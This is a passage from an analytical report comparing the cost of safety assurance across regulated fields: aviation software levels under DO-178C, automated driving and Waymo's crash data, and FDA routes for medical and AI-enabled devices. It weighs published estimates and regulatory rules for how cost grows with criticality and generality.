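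The origin of these ranges is unclear. The report labels them "industry experience", and Solcept's *What is the Development Effort?*, a guide from an engineering consultancy, says the report relies on "industry averages" of unknown source. Koopman notes that the report also contains less pessimistic cost models. One of the report's other models puts level B at 2.2 times the cost of level D, by Solcept's calculation, while the ranges above imply about 3.1 times. Solcept also gives its own table of hours per line, but the table draws partly on Koopman's post, so its agreement with these ranges adds little support for them.

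The Brazilian project is a better check. It produced about 170,000 lines of code in 270,560 hours, or about five lines per eight-hour day, which is near the slow end of the level A range. The real rate may have been slower, because an American supplier wrote the low-level software and it is unclear whether the company's published figures include the supplier's hours.

The company had forecast its effort with COCOMO II, a widely used formula that starts from a program's size and multiplies it by factors for reliability, complexity, staff experience and so on:

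Effort in person-months = 2.94 × (thousands of lines)^1.11 × (product of the factors)

The company was experienced and had a fixed function to build and a detailed standard to follow, but it still could not predict its costs closely. Using an expected size of 140,000 lines and factors that multiplied to 1.77, it forecast 1,257 person-months. The project took 1,780, about 42% more, and lasted 54 months instead of 31. The company suspected that the formula left out much of the work that DO-178C requires, but it had also underestimated the size of the software. With the actual size of 170,000 lines, the formula gives about 1,560 person-months, so the size error accounts for more than half of the shortfall.

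### A much lower estimate

In *DO-178C Costs Versus Benefits*, Hilderman calls the standard's high cost a myth. He estimates that level D software costs only 15% more than medium-quality consumer or financial software, and that level C costs 35% more than level D. Solcept reads his figures as adding another 10% for level B, which makes level B about 1.5 times as expensive as level D. Hilderman calls the step from B to A "quite minor". A program that took 300 person-days at level D would take about 450 at level B by Hilderman's figures and about 930 by the Rockwell Collins ranges.

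Hilderman gives technical reasons for his low figures. Level C already requires detailed tests, and those tests usually exercise 80–90% of the branches in the code, so covering the rest at level B takes little extra work. Level A systems have to be 100 times as reliable as level B systems, but he argues that this reliability comes mainly from duplicated hardware, which is expensive but comes out of a different budget.

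His firm, AFuzion, sells training and consulting to companies seeking certification, so it gains if they believe certification is affordable. He says his figures draw on dozens of reviews of companies' existing processes, but companies that hire a specialist may not be typical. His estimate that DO-178C adds 25–40% to initial software costs also seems inconsistent with his own step-by-step figures, since an increase of 15% followed by one of 35% comes to 55% at level C. Rockwell Collins sells certified radios and has no obvious reason to understate the cost of certifying them. According to Solcept, the Rockwell Collins report discussed the 25–40% estimate and put the addition at 75% or more.

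Much of the disagreement is about the starting point. Hilderman compares certified software with the work of a team that already writes requirements, reviews its code and tests it methodically. For such a team, most of level D is ordinary good practice. In Koopman's experience, good teams write up to 16 lines a day of solid mission-critical software, meaning software on which no lives depend. At that rate, 10,000 lines would take at least 625 person-days without any certification, which is above the level D range and well inside the level B range. Moving to level B would change little for a team with those habits, but a team that had never written down a requirement would have to pay the full cost of the added work.

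The two sources also compare different things. Hilderman estimates what the extra activities add to a given program. The Rockwell Collins ranges appear to come from different programs at different levels, and flight-control code is probably harder to write than code for a maintenance display, even without the standard's requirements. The ranges therefore probably overstate the effect of the level itself, while Hilderman's figures probably understate it for a newcomer. Moving one program from level D to level A might multiply its cost by about 1.5 to 8.

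### What practitioners thought they were paying for

Some of this money may buy little safety. In the late 1990s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) commissioned an investigation because it had received so many complaints about software certification. *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification* (Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues, 1999) reports a survey of developers, managers and certification staff at more than 70 American companies. Of the 300 replies, 292 were complete enough to analyse. All the questions concerned DO-178B, the previous version of the standard.

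| Activity | Called its cost substantial or worse | Called it somewhat or extremely valuable | Would do as much, or almost as much, if the standard did not require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MC/DC (level A staff only) | 75% | 48% | 24% |
| Traceability | 55% | 87% | 66% |
| Independence | 48% | 82% | 59% |
| Quality assurance | 32% | 57–79%, depending on the objective | 73% |

MC/DC stands out as expensive and of doubtful value. Among staff with level A experience, 71% said they never or rarely found errors with it. Yet 21 people said it had helped them find safety-critical errors, contradicting a common view in the industry that it never does. One respondent thought its main benefit was making designers more careful, because they knew they would have to pass the check. MC/DC could be worth its cost if a rare find prevents a crash, even though most people who perform it find little.

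Paperwork was a clearer case of waste. Some 55% of respondents had needed to make document updates near the end of a project that had no effect on the product's safety or maintenance, and most of them said these updates had delayed approval. Another 40% said they produced some data only for certification and never used it in development. Hayhurst and colleagues could not work out how much the unnecessary paperwork cost, partly because many respondents misunderstood what the rules required.

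The survey recorded opinions that nobody checked against accounts. But the respondents' industry was complaining about cost, so their support for traceability and independence is fairly convincing. Companies with many approvals also attributed less cost to quality assurance than companies with few, probably because they could spread the same staff and procedures over more projects. The cost of those staff and procedures is an example of the fixed cost F in the earlier cost function.

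### The price of criticality

These budgets all show how cost differs between more and less critical software. Each program has a fixed, narrow function that engineers can specify before they build it. Moving an altitude display from level D to level A would raise its cost without making it more general, so the aviation figures don't show how cost changes with generality.

Program size is the closest measure of generality in the data. With the COCOMO II exponent of 1.11, doubling the size of the Brazilian project would have multiplied its effort by about 2.2. If a system that did twice as much needed twice as much code, its cost would slightly more than double. But a large program can still be narrow, as in the Brazilian project, where all 170,000 lines of code helped to fly one aircraft.

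The length of a neural network's program does not indicate how much the network can do. The program can be short even if the network is large, because what the network has learned is stored as data in its weights. Pricing the program by the line would therefore give about the same cost for a network that finds runways as for one that answers questions on any subject.

Coverage has a similar problem. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* notes that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. Measuring coverage, which most level A staff considered a substantial expense, would cost almost nothing for a neural network, but a perfect score would be worthless. Traceability fails too, since nobody can link an individual weight to a requirement.

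These budgets also do not measure cost at equal confidence. Developers spend more at level A to get more confidence, but they don't measure how much they get. Showing a failure rate below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure, so showing a hundredfold improvement in reliability would take 100 times as many hours of testing. Hilderman can call the software cost of moving from level B to level A minor because the developer never has to run that test. Instead, the developer meets two more objectives, does some existing work more rigorously and relies on duplicated hardware.

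Interactions between systems may also raise costs. Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reported that Rockwell Collins had, for the first time, spent more on certification than on product development. It attributed the rise to more integrated and connected cockpits, and to the difficulty of getting approval in several countries. The first cause resembles the m·d term in the cost function, since each new connection gives engineers another interaction to check. The second is unrelated to how the system works, and the two are hard to separate in a company's total.

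### Which learned components regulators accept

Aviation regulators have begun to allow machine learning, but only where failures would do little harm or a person can catch them. Under its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the FAA works case by case within its existing rules. Its first approvals are for networks that stop learning before they go into service.

Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describe an early example, Collins's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests an efficient altitude to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needed much more computing power. Collins chose a level D function so that it and the FAA could work out what evidence to ask for without putting a flight at risk.

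Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating domain, details of the training data and how engineers had collected it, and the results of tests against the requirements. The two then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the rules for several categories of equipment. Comparing the project's budget with that of an ordinary level D program would show how much learning adds to the cost when criticality stays the same. The comparison would show little about how cost grows with generality, because the network does one job.

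EASA started with general guidance that divides AI systems into three levels by how much authority they have. These levels are separate from the letters A to E. Level 1 systems assist a person. Level 2 systems work in a team with a person, and EASA says they can take decisions automatically under human oversight. Level 3 covers more advanced automation, which EASA has left for later.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance centres on "learning assurance", which adds a second cycle of work to ordinary software development. The developer has to show that the data suit the intended operating domain, that the trained model performs well on separate test data, and that there is a measurable limit to how much worse it might do on new inputs. The developer must also show that moving the model from the training computers to the aircraft's computer does not degrade it. If the hardware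 later changes, the developer must reassess which evidence still holds.

At first, EASA will not accept learned components at level A or B, and at other levels it will accept only those trained offline on labelled examples. It also will not lower the assurance requirements for a learned component on the grounds that it is a small part of a larger system. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute these limits to the industry's short experience with machine learning and its lack of accepted assurance methods. They expected the first formal European approvals by the end of 2025.

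In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, partly to meet the European Union's AI Act. The proposal prepares for rules on level 1 and level 2 systems and covers both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to adapt the framework to each part of aviation.

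The runway detector has one job and a narrow operating domain, so its developer can assemble the evidence EASA requires. The rules exclude it only if a landing depends on it, because that puts it at level A or B. A general agent would have trouble even at level D. Developers usually train its language model to predict text and then refine it by reinforcement learning, but EASA's rules initially cover only training on labelled examples. Without a stated operating domain, developers also cannot show that the training data cover it, nor can they bound the model's error on new inputs. Restricting the agent to one specified function would help, but the developer would then be seeking approval for a narrow system.

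The industry standard has taken years to develop, even for narrow components. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, began work on guidelines for machine learning in 2019. In August 2025, the two bodies aimed to publish the guidelines in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gives a target of 31 December 2026. Until the guidelines are published, applicants have to negotiate more of their evidence with the regulator, and a price per line of code would not include the added staff time and delay.

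Researchers are already working on the functions that EASA excludes. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) develops a safety argument for a learned system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. It treats the system as level A and uses it as a test case for the method of argument. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), which reports on three years of work, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such components with confidence.

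## What do car makers' budgets show?

The aviation standard grades software by the harm a failure could do. In cars, cost also depends on whether a driver is watching the road. A system that drives on motorways and lets the driver look away costs up to $1.5 billion to develop. A system that can also drive on city streets, but needs the driver's constant attention, costs about half as much. These figures come from a McKinsey industry survey reported in *Carmakers Push Toward ‘Eyes-Off’ Driving, Raising Questions of Safety, Liability*, a February 2026 Reuters story in Claims Journal. The system that handles fewer kinds of road costs more, so cost does not always rise with generality.

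### Who watches the road

The car industry uses a scale of automation levels from SAE International. Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ mainly in who has to watch the road. The definitions below follow *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund.

| Level | Who watches the road | When the system cannot cope | Example |
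|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The driver, all the time | The driver has to notice and take over | Ford's BlueCruise |
| 3 | The system, within stated limits | The system asks the driver to take over, and drives until they do | Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot |
| 4 | The system alone, within stated limits | The system has to bring the car to safety itself | Waymo's robotaxis |

A Level 5 car would drive itself anywhere and in all conditions, and nobody has built one. "Level 2+" is an informal name for the more capable Level 2 systems, including those that work in cities.

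A system with a higher level of automation can have a narrower operating domain. Mercedes-Benz introduced Drive Pilot in 2021 as the first Level 3 system on sale. According to the International Energy Agency's page *Autonomous vehicles*, it works only on motorways in parts of Germany and the United States, in dense traffic and good weather, at up to 95 km/h. Tesla's Full Self-Driving can also handle city streets, but it counts as Level 2 because the driver has to pay attention.

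Drive Pilot gives the driver ten seconds' warning before handing back control. At 95 km/h the car covers about 264 metres in that time. The system therefore has to recognise situations it can't handle while they are still some way off, and then keep driving safely until the driver is ready. A Level 2 system doesn't have to do this, because its driver should already be watching the road.

### Three standards for three kinds of problem

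ISO 26262 covers faults in a car's electronics and software, such as a dead sensor or a crashed program. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the driver could avoid the harm. These ratings determine a grade from A to D, with D the strictest (in aviation, A is the strictest). A potentially fatal hazard that could occur on almost any trip gets a B if nearly every driver could avoid it, but the same hazard gets a D if many drivers could not, for example because they may be looking away.

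ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A camera and its neural network may work as designed and still mistake a white lorry for bright sky. Developers have to search for situations that trigger such errors and argue that few dangerous situations remain undiscovered. They also have to consider foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who trusts a Level 2 system enough to read a book. This work grows with the operating domain, since every new type of road or weather adds situations to examine.

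UL 4600 sets out what the safety case for an autonomous product should address. Philip Koopman, whose post supplied the aviation productivity ranges, led the drafting. The standard lists hazards and common mistakes, and the developer has to deal with each one or justify not doing so. It also requires an independent assessment of the result, but it sets no minimum level of driving performance.

### What the $1.5 billion covers

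It is unclear how much of the $1.5 billion development budget goes on assurance. McKinsey's *Where to next?*, a report on the firm's latest industry survey, groups software development, testing and validation together. Respondents thought these costs might be four to seven times as high for robotaxis and driverless trucks as for systems with little autonomy.

The Reuters figures probably cover software, including testing and validation, but not hardware development. McKinsey's respondents expected robotaxi software to cost more than $3 billion before it is ready for the market. Dividing $3 billion by four to seven gives roughly $430–750 million for a low-autonomy system, and the top of that range equals half of $1.5 billion.

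An earlier McKinsey survey also found that robotaxis need more investment than Level 3 motorway driving. *Autonomous vehicles moving forward*, which reports the 2023 results, gives more than $5 billion for robotaxis and more than $2 billion for Level 3, counting all investment up to the first commercial launch. McKinsey says robotaxi estimates have risen slightly since then, so the newer figure of $3 billion cannot cover all the same investment. The apparent fall for Level 3, from more than $2 billion to $1.5 billion, is therefore more likely to reflect a change in what McKinsey counted than a saving.

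| System | Who watches | Roads | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | Driver | Motorways and city streets | About $750 million |
| Level 3 | System, with the driver on standby | Motorways | Up to $1.5 billion |
| Level 4 robotaxi | System alone | Mostly city streets, in chosen areas | More than $3 billion |

The Level 2 system and the robotaxi both have to handle city traffic, but the robotaxi costs at least four times as much. This is even though it drives only in areas its operator has chosen, while a Level 2 car has to work wherever its owner takes it. Removing the driver seems to raise the cost far more than the smaller territory lowers it.

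Breadth may also explain part of why the cost at least doubles from Level 3 to the robotaxi. City streets have pedestrians, cyclists and junctions that motorways lack. But the robotaxi also has no standby driver, and the two effects can't be separated using the survey.

All these numbers are estimates by people in the industry, and nobody has checked them against accounts. They also change a lot over time. The 2023 estimates for Level 3 motorway driving and for robotaxis were about double those of 2021. The estimates are good enough to compare systems whose costs differ by a factor of several, but a 30% difference would mean little.

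McKinsey's respondents thought the cost of developing hardware depended more on the type of vehicle than on its degree of autonomy. But each Level 3 car costs more to build because, as the IEA notes, it needs much more redundancy. If a steering motor fails at Level 2, the driver can take the wheel at once, but at Level 3 a backup has to steer until the driver is ready. Some of the money spent on assurance therefore goes into extra hardware, as it does with the duplicated computers in airliners.

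Most of the software budget is a fixed cost, which favours companies that can spread it over many cars. Before BMW launched its first Level 3 car, carsales reported that Frank Weber, then the company's development chief, expected the industry's dozens of competing efforts to shrink to two or three technologies.

### How much a watching driver saves

McKinsey's *Reinventing autonomous driving in the age of generative AI* points out that a supervising driver reduces the burden of proving that the whole system is safe. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a car maker wants to show that its cars have fewer than one serious crash in 100 million miles. With no driver, the 3/p rule calls for about 300 million miles without a serious crash. If a driver corrects 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, the system can make one such error every million miles and still meet the target, so the maker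 needs only about 3 million miles without a dangerous error.

The saving depends heavily on how reliably drivers correct the system's errors. If they correct only nine in ten, the maker needs 30 million miles. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising can wear down drivers' attention, and that many drivers trust these systems too much. A system that rarely makes mistakes could make this worse by giving drivers less practice at catching them.

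To be as confident in a Level 2 system as in a Level 3 system, a maker would have to pay to measure how often real drivers catch errors. A maker that simply assumes drivers are attentive spends less but has less reason for confidence. The gap between $750 million and $1.5 billion could therefore be smaller if makers sought equal confidence at both levels.

The driver also takes much of the blame when a Level 2 car crashes. At Level 3, according to the IEA, legal responsibility shifts to the manufacturer while the system is driving. Analysts in the Reuters story said only that the manufacturer is more likely to be liable, and the story cites a 2025 law journal article that found liability unclear. This uncertainty is expensive because a maker has to budget for the possibility that a court will hold it responsible for every crash.

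Paul Thomas, who runs Bosch's North American business, told Reuters that the industry doesn't know whether Level 3 will ever make financial sense, and some car makers have already halted their programmes. The reasons include development cost and uncertain demand for a system with such narrow limits.

Industry leaders disagree about how much of the problem is assurance. In the survey behind *Where to next?*, high costs were the biggest difficulty, and liability and regulation came in the middle. In an informal McKinsey poll of a little over 40 people in November 2025, safety assurance came first with 23% (about ten people), ahead of in-car computing and legal uncertainty with 14% each.

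Supervision also affects which designs a maker can afford to assure. Some developers now train one large model to turn camera images directly into driving decisions, an approach called end-to-end learning. About two thirds of the experts in McKinsey's survey expected it to cut development costs by at least a tenth. But engineers often cannot tell why such a model made a decision, which makes validation harder. The experts thought purely end-to-end systems might remain in use up to Level 2+, where a driver can step in and the maker has less to prove. Fewer than 10% expected them to dominate above Level 3.

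### More cities, more miles

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, opened its service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo's safety data. That is close to the 275 million miles without a death that Kalra and Paddock calculated a developer would need, but the two figures are only roughly comparable because Waymo reports deaths together with serious injuries and has changed its software many times over those miles.

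The breakdown by city shows how breadth affects the evidence. The table counts a crash as serious if someone is seriously injured or killed. The miles needed come from applying the 3/p rule to the human crash rate in each city, assuming that Waymo has no serious crashes over that distance.

| Area | Waymo's driverless miles | Human drivers' serious crashes per million miles | Clean miles needed to show Waymo is no worse | Waymo's serious crashes |
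|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.10 | 30 million | About 1 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.39 | 8 million | About 2 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.15 | 20 million | 0 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.17 | 18 million | 0 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.22 | 14 million | 0 |

Waymo has had no serious crash in Atlanta, but it has not driven enough miles there to support a separate safety claim for the city. It has only just driven enough in Austin. Phoenix requires the most miles because human drivers there crash least, which gives Waymo a lower rate to match.

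Supporting a separate claim for each of the five areas takes about 90 million clean miles in total, while supporting a single claim about their average takes about 14 million. The agent's developer faced the same choice earlier, with task types instead of cities. The ratio here is about six to one because human crash rates differ between cities.

A company entering a sixth city would save a lot if it could reuse evidence from the first five, and Waymo's data provide some grounds for this. Human drivers' injury crashes range from 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco, while Waymo's range only from 0.52 in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles. If the system performs about as well in dense San Francisco as in spread-out Phoenix, another city similar to these is unlikely to produce a very different result. An assurance team might then concentrate on the new city's unusual features,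 such as its trams or local traffic rules.

That argument is much weaker for motorways and snow. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets and excludes motorways from the human figures. A car on a motorway has to detect hazards from further away, and stopping in its lane when it can't interpret the scene could cause a high-speed collision. None of the five areas gets much snow, which hides lane markings, blocks sensors and lengthens braking distances. Adding either motorways or snow would require new hazard analysis and tests as well as more miles of driving. Snowy motorways would need separate evidence, since results from dry motorways and snowy streets might not show how the car would perform there.

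Waymo's data cover miles and crashes, so they don't show what any of these additions cost. Many of the miles bring in fares, so the evidence they provide is cheap, but it comes too late to justify a launch. Waymo describes its crash record as retrospective validation and says it uses the methods in its safety case to judge whether the cars are ready.

Waymo published an outline of that safety case in 2023. Its top claim is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk, and below that it divides hazards into three layers. Architectural hazards come from the equipment, such as a failed computer. Behavioural hazards come from how the car drives, such as misjudging a gap in traffic. Operational hazards come from running the service, such as a passenger leaving a door open or a stopped car blocking a fire engine. The driver of a private car handles most operational hazards, but a robotaxi company has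 to show that it can manage them itself.

### What independent researchers found

Waymo reports that over its 271.3 million miles it had 82% fewer injury crashes, and 95% fewer serious ones, than human drivers would have had on the same streets. In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) checked the company's record for 2021 to 2024 using a different method, comparing about 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same places. Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

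The results varied widely between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, on a small sample. Waymo's own figure for San Francisco is a 90% reduction, but it counts only crashes with injuries and runs to June 2026. It also adjusts the human rate for unreported crashes and for the parts of the city where Waymo drives most. IIHS counted any crash that a reasonable person would report to the police. Both methods are defensible, but a regulator's view of Waymo's safety in San Francisco would depend heavily on which one they saw.

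The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported two limits of the IIHS study. During the study period, Waymo did not drive on motorways, which account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Its cars also often travel empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carried no passenger in the third quarter of 2026. Empty seats cannot explain the whole difference, because Waymo also reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

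The study shows how much work monitoring takes. American rules require companies to report crashes but not the miles they drive, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Teoh and colleagues removed hundreds of duplicate records, then discarded incidents that were not real crashes or did not involve automation on a public road. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged about 22% serious enough to compare with police records. They call this method unsustainable as fleets grow. Insurers, through IIHS, paid for this part of the monitoring, although the earlier breakdown of assurance costs assigned it to developers and deployers.

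### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN's global rules for driverless cars will make some of this work compulsory. The vehicle standards forum adopted them on 24 June 2026 and amended about ninety older regulations to fit, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) show that the forum had prepared two parallel texts. One falls under a 1958 agreement whose members include European countries that approve vehicles before sale, and the other under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

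According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a law firm's analysis of the January draft, the manufacturer has to state the operating domain, including geographic limits, road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and the traffic the car will meet. The safety case has to cover that whole domain, so a manufacturer that widens the domain also has to extend the safety case.

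The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads. Simulation can produce thousands of rare events cheaply, but the manufacturer also has to show that the simulator is realistic enough to trust. Testers can stage dangerous situations with dummies on a track. Driving on real roads can expose problems that nobody thought to simulate or stage. Authorities can ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests if they find the evidence weak.

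The safety management system is the company's set of procedures for managing safety from development until the cars leave service. Both internal and external auditors check it. The manufacturer also has to update its hazard analysis with what it learns from monitoring. Each car has to carry a recorder that stores data for investigators.

The rules require cars to be at least as safe as a competent human driver, but the draft set no numerical target. The amount of testing needed depends heavily on which human driver the cars are compared with, as the gap between Phoenix and San Francisco showed. A competent driver is presumably safer than the average driver in both cities.

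The UN's announcement doesn't estimate the cost of compliance. Common rules should save some money by letting a manufacturer reuse much of one safety case in several countries. The IEA lists differences in certification among the obstacles to Level 3. But the saving may be modest, because countries can add stricter requirements. China's representative said its national rules would contain extra and more detailed provisions, and Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the UN text.

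The rules apply only to systems that perform the whole driving task. They don't cover a Level 2 system, however many kinds of road it can handle, as long as the driver remains responsible for watching the road.

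## What do medical device budgets show?

The use a company states for a medical device affects what it has to prove, just as the job a carmaker gives the driver does for a Level 2 car. In the United States, the stated use and its risks determine how the company applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), what evidence it needs and what fee it pays.

### Three routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, as the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains. Most low-risk devices, such as tongue depressors, need no review before sale. The rest usually reach the market by one of three routes. The fees in the table come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and apply from October 2026. Small businesses pay a quarter of these fees.

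| Route | Which devices | What the company has to show | Application fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly moderate risk, with a similar device already on the market | The device is "substantially equivalent" to the existing one in intended use, technology and performance | $28,653 |
| De Novo | Low or moderate risk, but a new type | The device is safe and effective under rules the FDA sets for the new type | $191,020 |
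| Premarket approval | High risk | The device is safe and effective, usually with evidence from clinical trials | $636,732 |

The 510(k) route is by far the most used. In 2009 the FDA cleared about 3,000 products this way and gave only 15 new premarket approvals. The route is cheaper partly because the company can rely on what the FDA already accepts about a similar older device. Littlewood and Strigini had reservations about relying on such similarity for software.

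Permission to sell a medical device covers only the intended use that the company stated. For example, a company may have permission to sell software that flags urgent scans so that a radiologist reads them sooner. The same network might be able to diagnose patients by itself, but the company needs new permission to sell it for that purpose. The intended use limits the safety claim much as the operating domain does for a car. For an approved high-risk device, adding a use that needs substantial clinical data carries a fee of $509,386, which is 80% of the fee for a new device.

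### Two estimates of the cost of regulation

FDA fees are a small part of what companies spend. Two studies estimated the rest, and their headline figures seem impossible to reconcile.

Makower, Meer and Denend (2010), in *FDA Impact on U.S. Medical Technology Innovation*, surveyed 204 companies. Bringing a 510(k) device to market cost an average of $31 million, including $24 million for stages that depended on the FDA. For a high-risk device, the average was $94 million, including $75 million for those stages. The FDA-dependent stages therefore made up almost 80% of the cost in both cases.

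In *Estimated Cost of Developing a Therapeutic Complex Medical Device in the US*, Sertkaya, DeVries and colleagues (2022) used a model to estimate the cost of developing a high-risk treatment device, such as a pacemaker. Their estimate was $54 million per device, or $522 million including the cost of failed devices and of tying up investors' money. FDA submission and review made up 0.5% of the larger figure.

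Most of the gap arises because the two studies define regulatory spending differently. Sertkaya and colleagues attribute roughly 30% of the spending in Makower and colleagues' earlier study to work before clinical trials, 50% to trials and 20% to getting approval, so the earlier study's $75 million regulatory figure must include trials. The table applies the same boundaries to both studies.

| Share of the cost of a high-risk device | Makower and colleagues | Sertkaya and colleagues, money spent on one device | Sertkaya and colleagues, with failures and capital |
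|---|---|---|---|
| FDA submission and review | About 20% | 3% | 0.5% |
| Submission, review and clinical trials | About 70% | 63% | 15% |

The shares of direct spending are close when trials are included. The amounts are still far apart, since $94 million in 2010 was worth $119 million in the 2018 dollars that Sertkaya and colleagues use.

The first row differs because Makower and colleagues included a company's running costs during the review. The companies they surveyed had a median of 33 employees, and most had one family of products, so a small firm had to keep paying its staff before it could sell anything. Each month of the premarket approval process cost more than $740,000. Over the 17.4 months of review in Sertkaya and colleagues' later model, that comes to about $13 million, about seven times the $1.9 million the model counts. Sertkaya and colleagues left out running costs because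 a larger company can cover them with income from its other products.

The last column adjusts each stage's cost for failure and time. Only 13.7% of devices that enter the earliest stage reach the market, so the model divides that stage's $20 million by 0.137 to get $146 million per success. It then adds the 10.4% a year that investors could have earned elsewhere. About 13 years pass between the start of the project and approval, so the early stage's cost grows to $443 million. Review comes last and most devices pass it, so its cost grows only from $1.9 million to $2.5 million, and its share of the total shrinks.

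A stage that accounts for a small share of the cost can also have a large effect on the total. Eastern Research Group's *Therapeutic Complex Medical Device Development* used this kind of model to estimate that making FDA review and communication more efficient would cut the expected cost by 22.4%, and that simplifying trial protocols would cut it by 33.4%. The first saving is many times the cost of review, presumably because the FDA's requests and delays affect other stages.

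The second row of the table is closer to assurance cost than the first, but it is only a rough measure. It leaves out laboratory and animal safety tests, which Sertkaya and colleagues group with design work, and it includes trials of how well the device works. The FDA also does not cause all of this spending, since doctors and health insurers would want trial results even if the law did not require them.

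Both studies have weaknesses. Associations of device manufacturers and venture capital firms supported the 2010 survey, and Makower ran a device developer. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers checked the calculations but not the method. Companies chose whether to take part. Makower and colleagues concede that their sample probably favoured innovative products that needed clinical data, so their $31 million figure is a poor guide to the cost of an ordinary 510(k) device that closely resembles an older one. Sertkaya and colleagues relied on nine experts to estimate the cost of the early stage. Their 95% interval for spending on one device runs from $25 million to $200 million.

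The survey's high-risk devices cost three times as much as its 510(k) devices. As with the aviation levels, that difference mostly reflects criticality. A pacemaker performs only one function, but it is expensive because the patient could die if it stops. Sertkaya and colleagues excluded diagnostic devices, and neither study gives a separate figure for software sold without hardware, so their estimates don't cover most AI products.

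### Being first

A company with a new type of device can't point to an earlier one, and the FDA may not yet know what evidence to ask for, so approval takes longer. Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk device in a category spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in approval than later ones. Stern estimated that a delay that long costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

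Approval times depended little on how novel the technology was, and they fell after the FDA published clear guidelines for a type of device. So part of the cost to the first company to seek approval for a type of device comes from the lack of settled rules. In the 2010 survey, 81% of companies agreed that the FDA has particular difficulty with truly novel technologies, but companies waiting for approval are not impartial.

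A general medical assistant would probably face this delay, since no earlier product has a similar intended use. If Stern's explanation holds for software, some of the assistant's extra cost would disappear once the FDA had reviewed a few such products, but the cost of testing it on many tasks would remain.

### What AI devices do

The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to the software company IntuitionLabs. The true number of such devices is probably higher, since the FDA finds them by searching public summaries for AI-related terms. Radiology accounted for 76% of the devices authorised by the end of 2025. A study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found few devices in many specialties that provide a large share of American care.

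Nearly all these products were cleared by comparison with an earlier one. FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* counted 1,247 devices in an earlier version of the list, 96% of which had come through the 510(k) route. A company that makes software to detect a collapsed lung can compare it with existing lung software and test it on a fixed set of labelled images.

Assurance costs that favoured narrow products would produce this pattern. But hospitals also store millions of scans in standard digital formats, which makes image software easier to build. The list isn't enough to separate these explanations, and it omits products that companies abandoned because of the cost.

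Generative AI, which produces text or other content, has not yet reached the list. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* found that, as of September 2026, the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or runs on a large language model. Some are on their way. In 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status, which brings closer contact with reviewers and priority in the queue, to at least three:

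- RecovryAI's application for patients, in March.
- Aidoc's First Read, which drafts reports on chest X-rays, in June, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).
- Harrison.ai's software for drafting radiology reports, which the company announced in November in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026).

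This status does not allow a company to sell the product. A drafted report is harder to test than a flag for one condition because it can include any abnormality, describe it vaguely or leave it out, and two radiologists may disagree about whether an omission matters.

### Eleven findings from one model

The FDA has cleared devices built on foundation models, which are large models, such as language models, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. In January 2026 it cleared Aidoc's triage software for body CT scans. The software looks for 11 conditions, including appendicitis, bowel obstruction and pelvic fracture, and alerts clinicians to scans that may need urgent attention. Hall (2026) reports in *FDA Clears CT-Based AI Triage Platform from Aidoc* that, with three earlier clearances, the company's platform covers 14 conditions.

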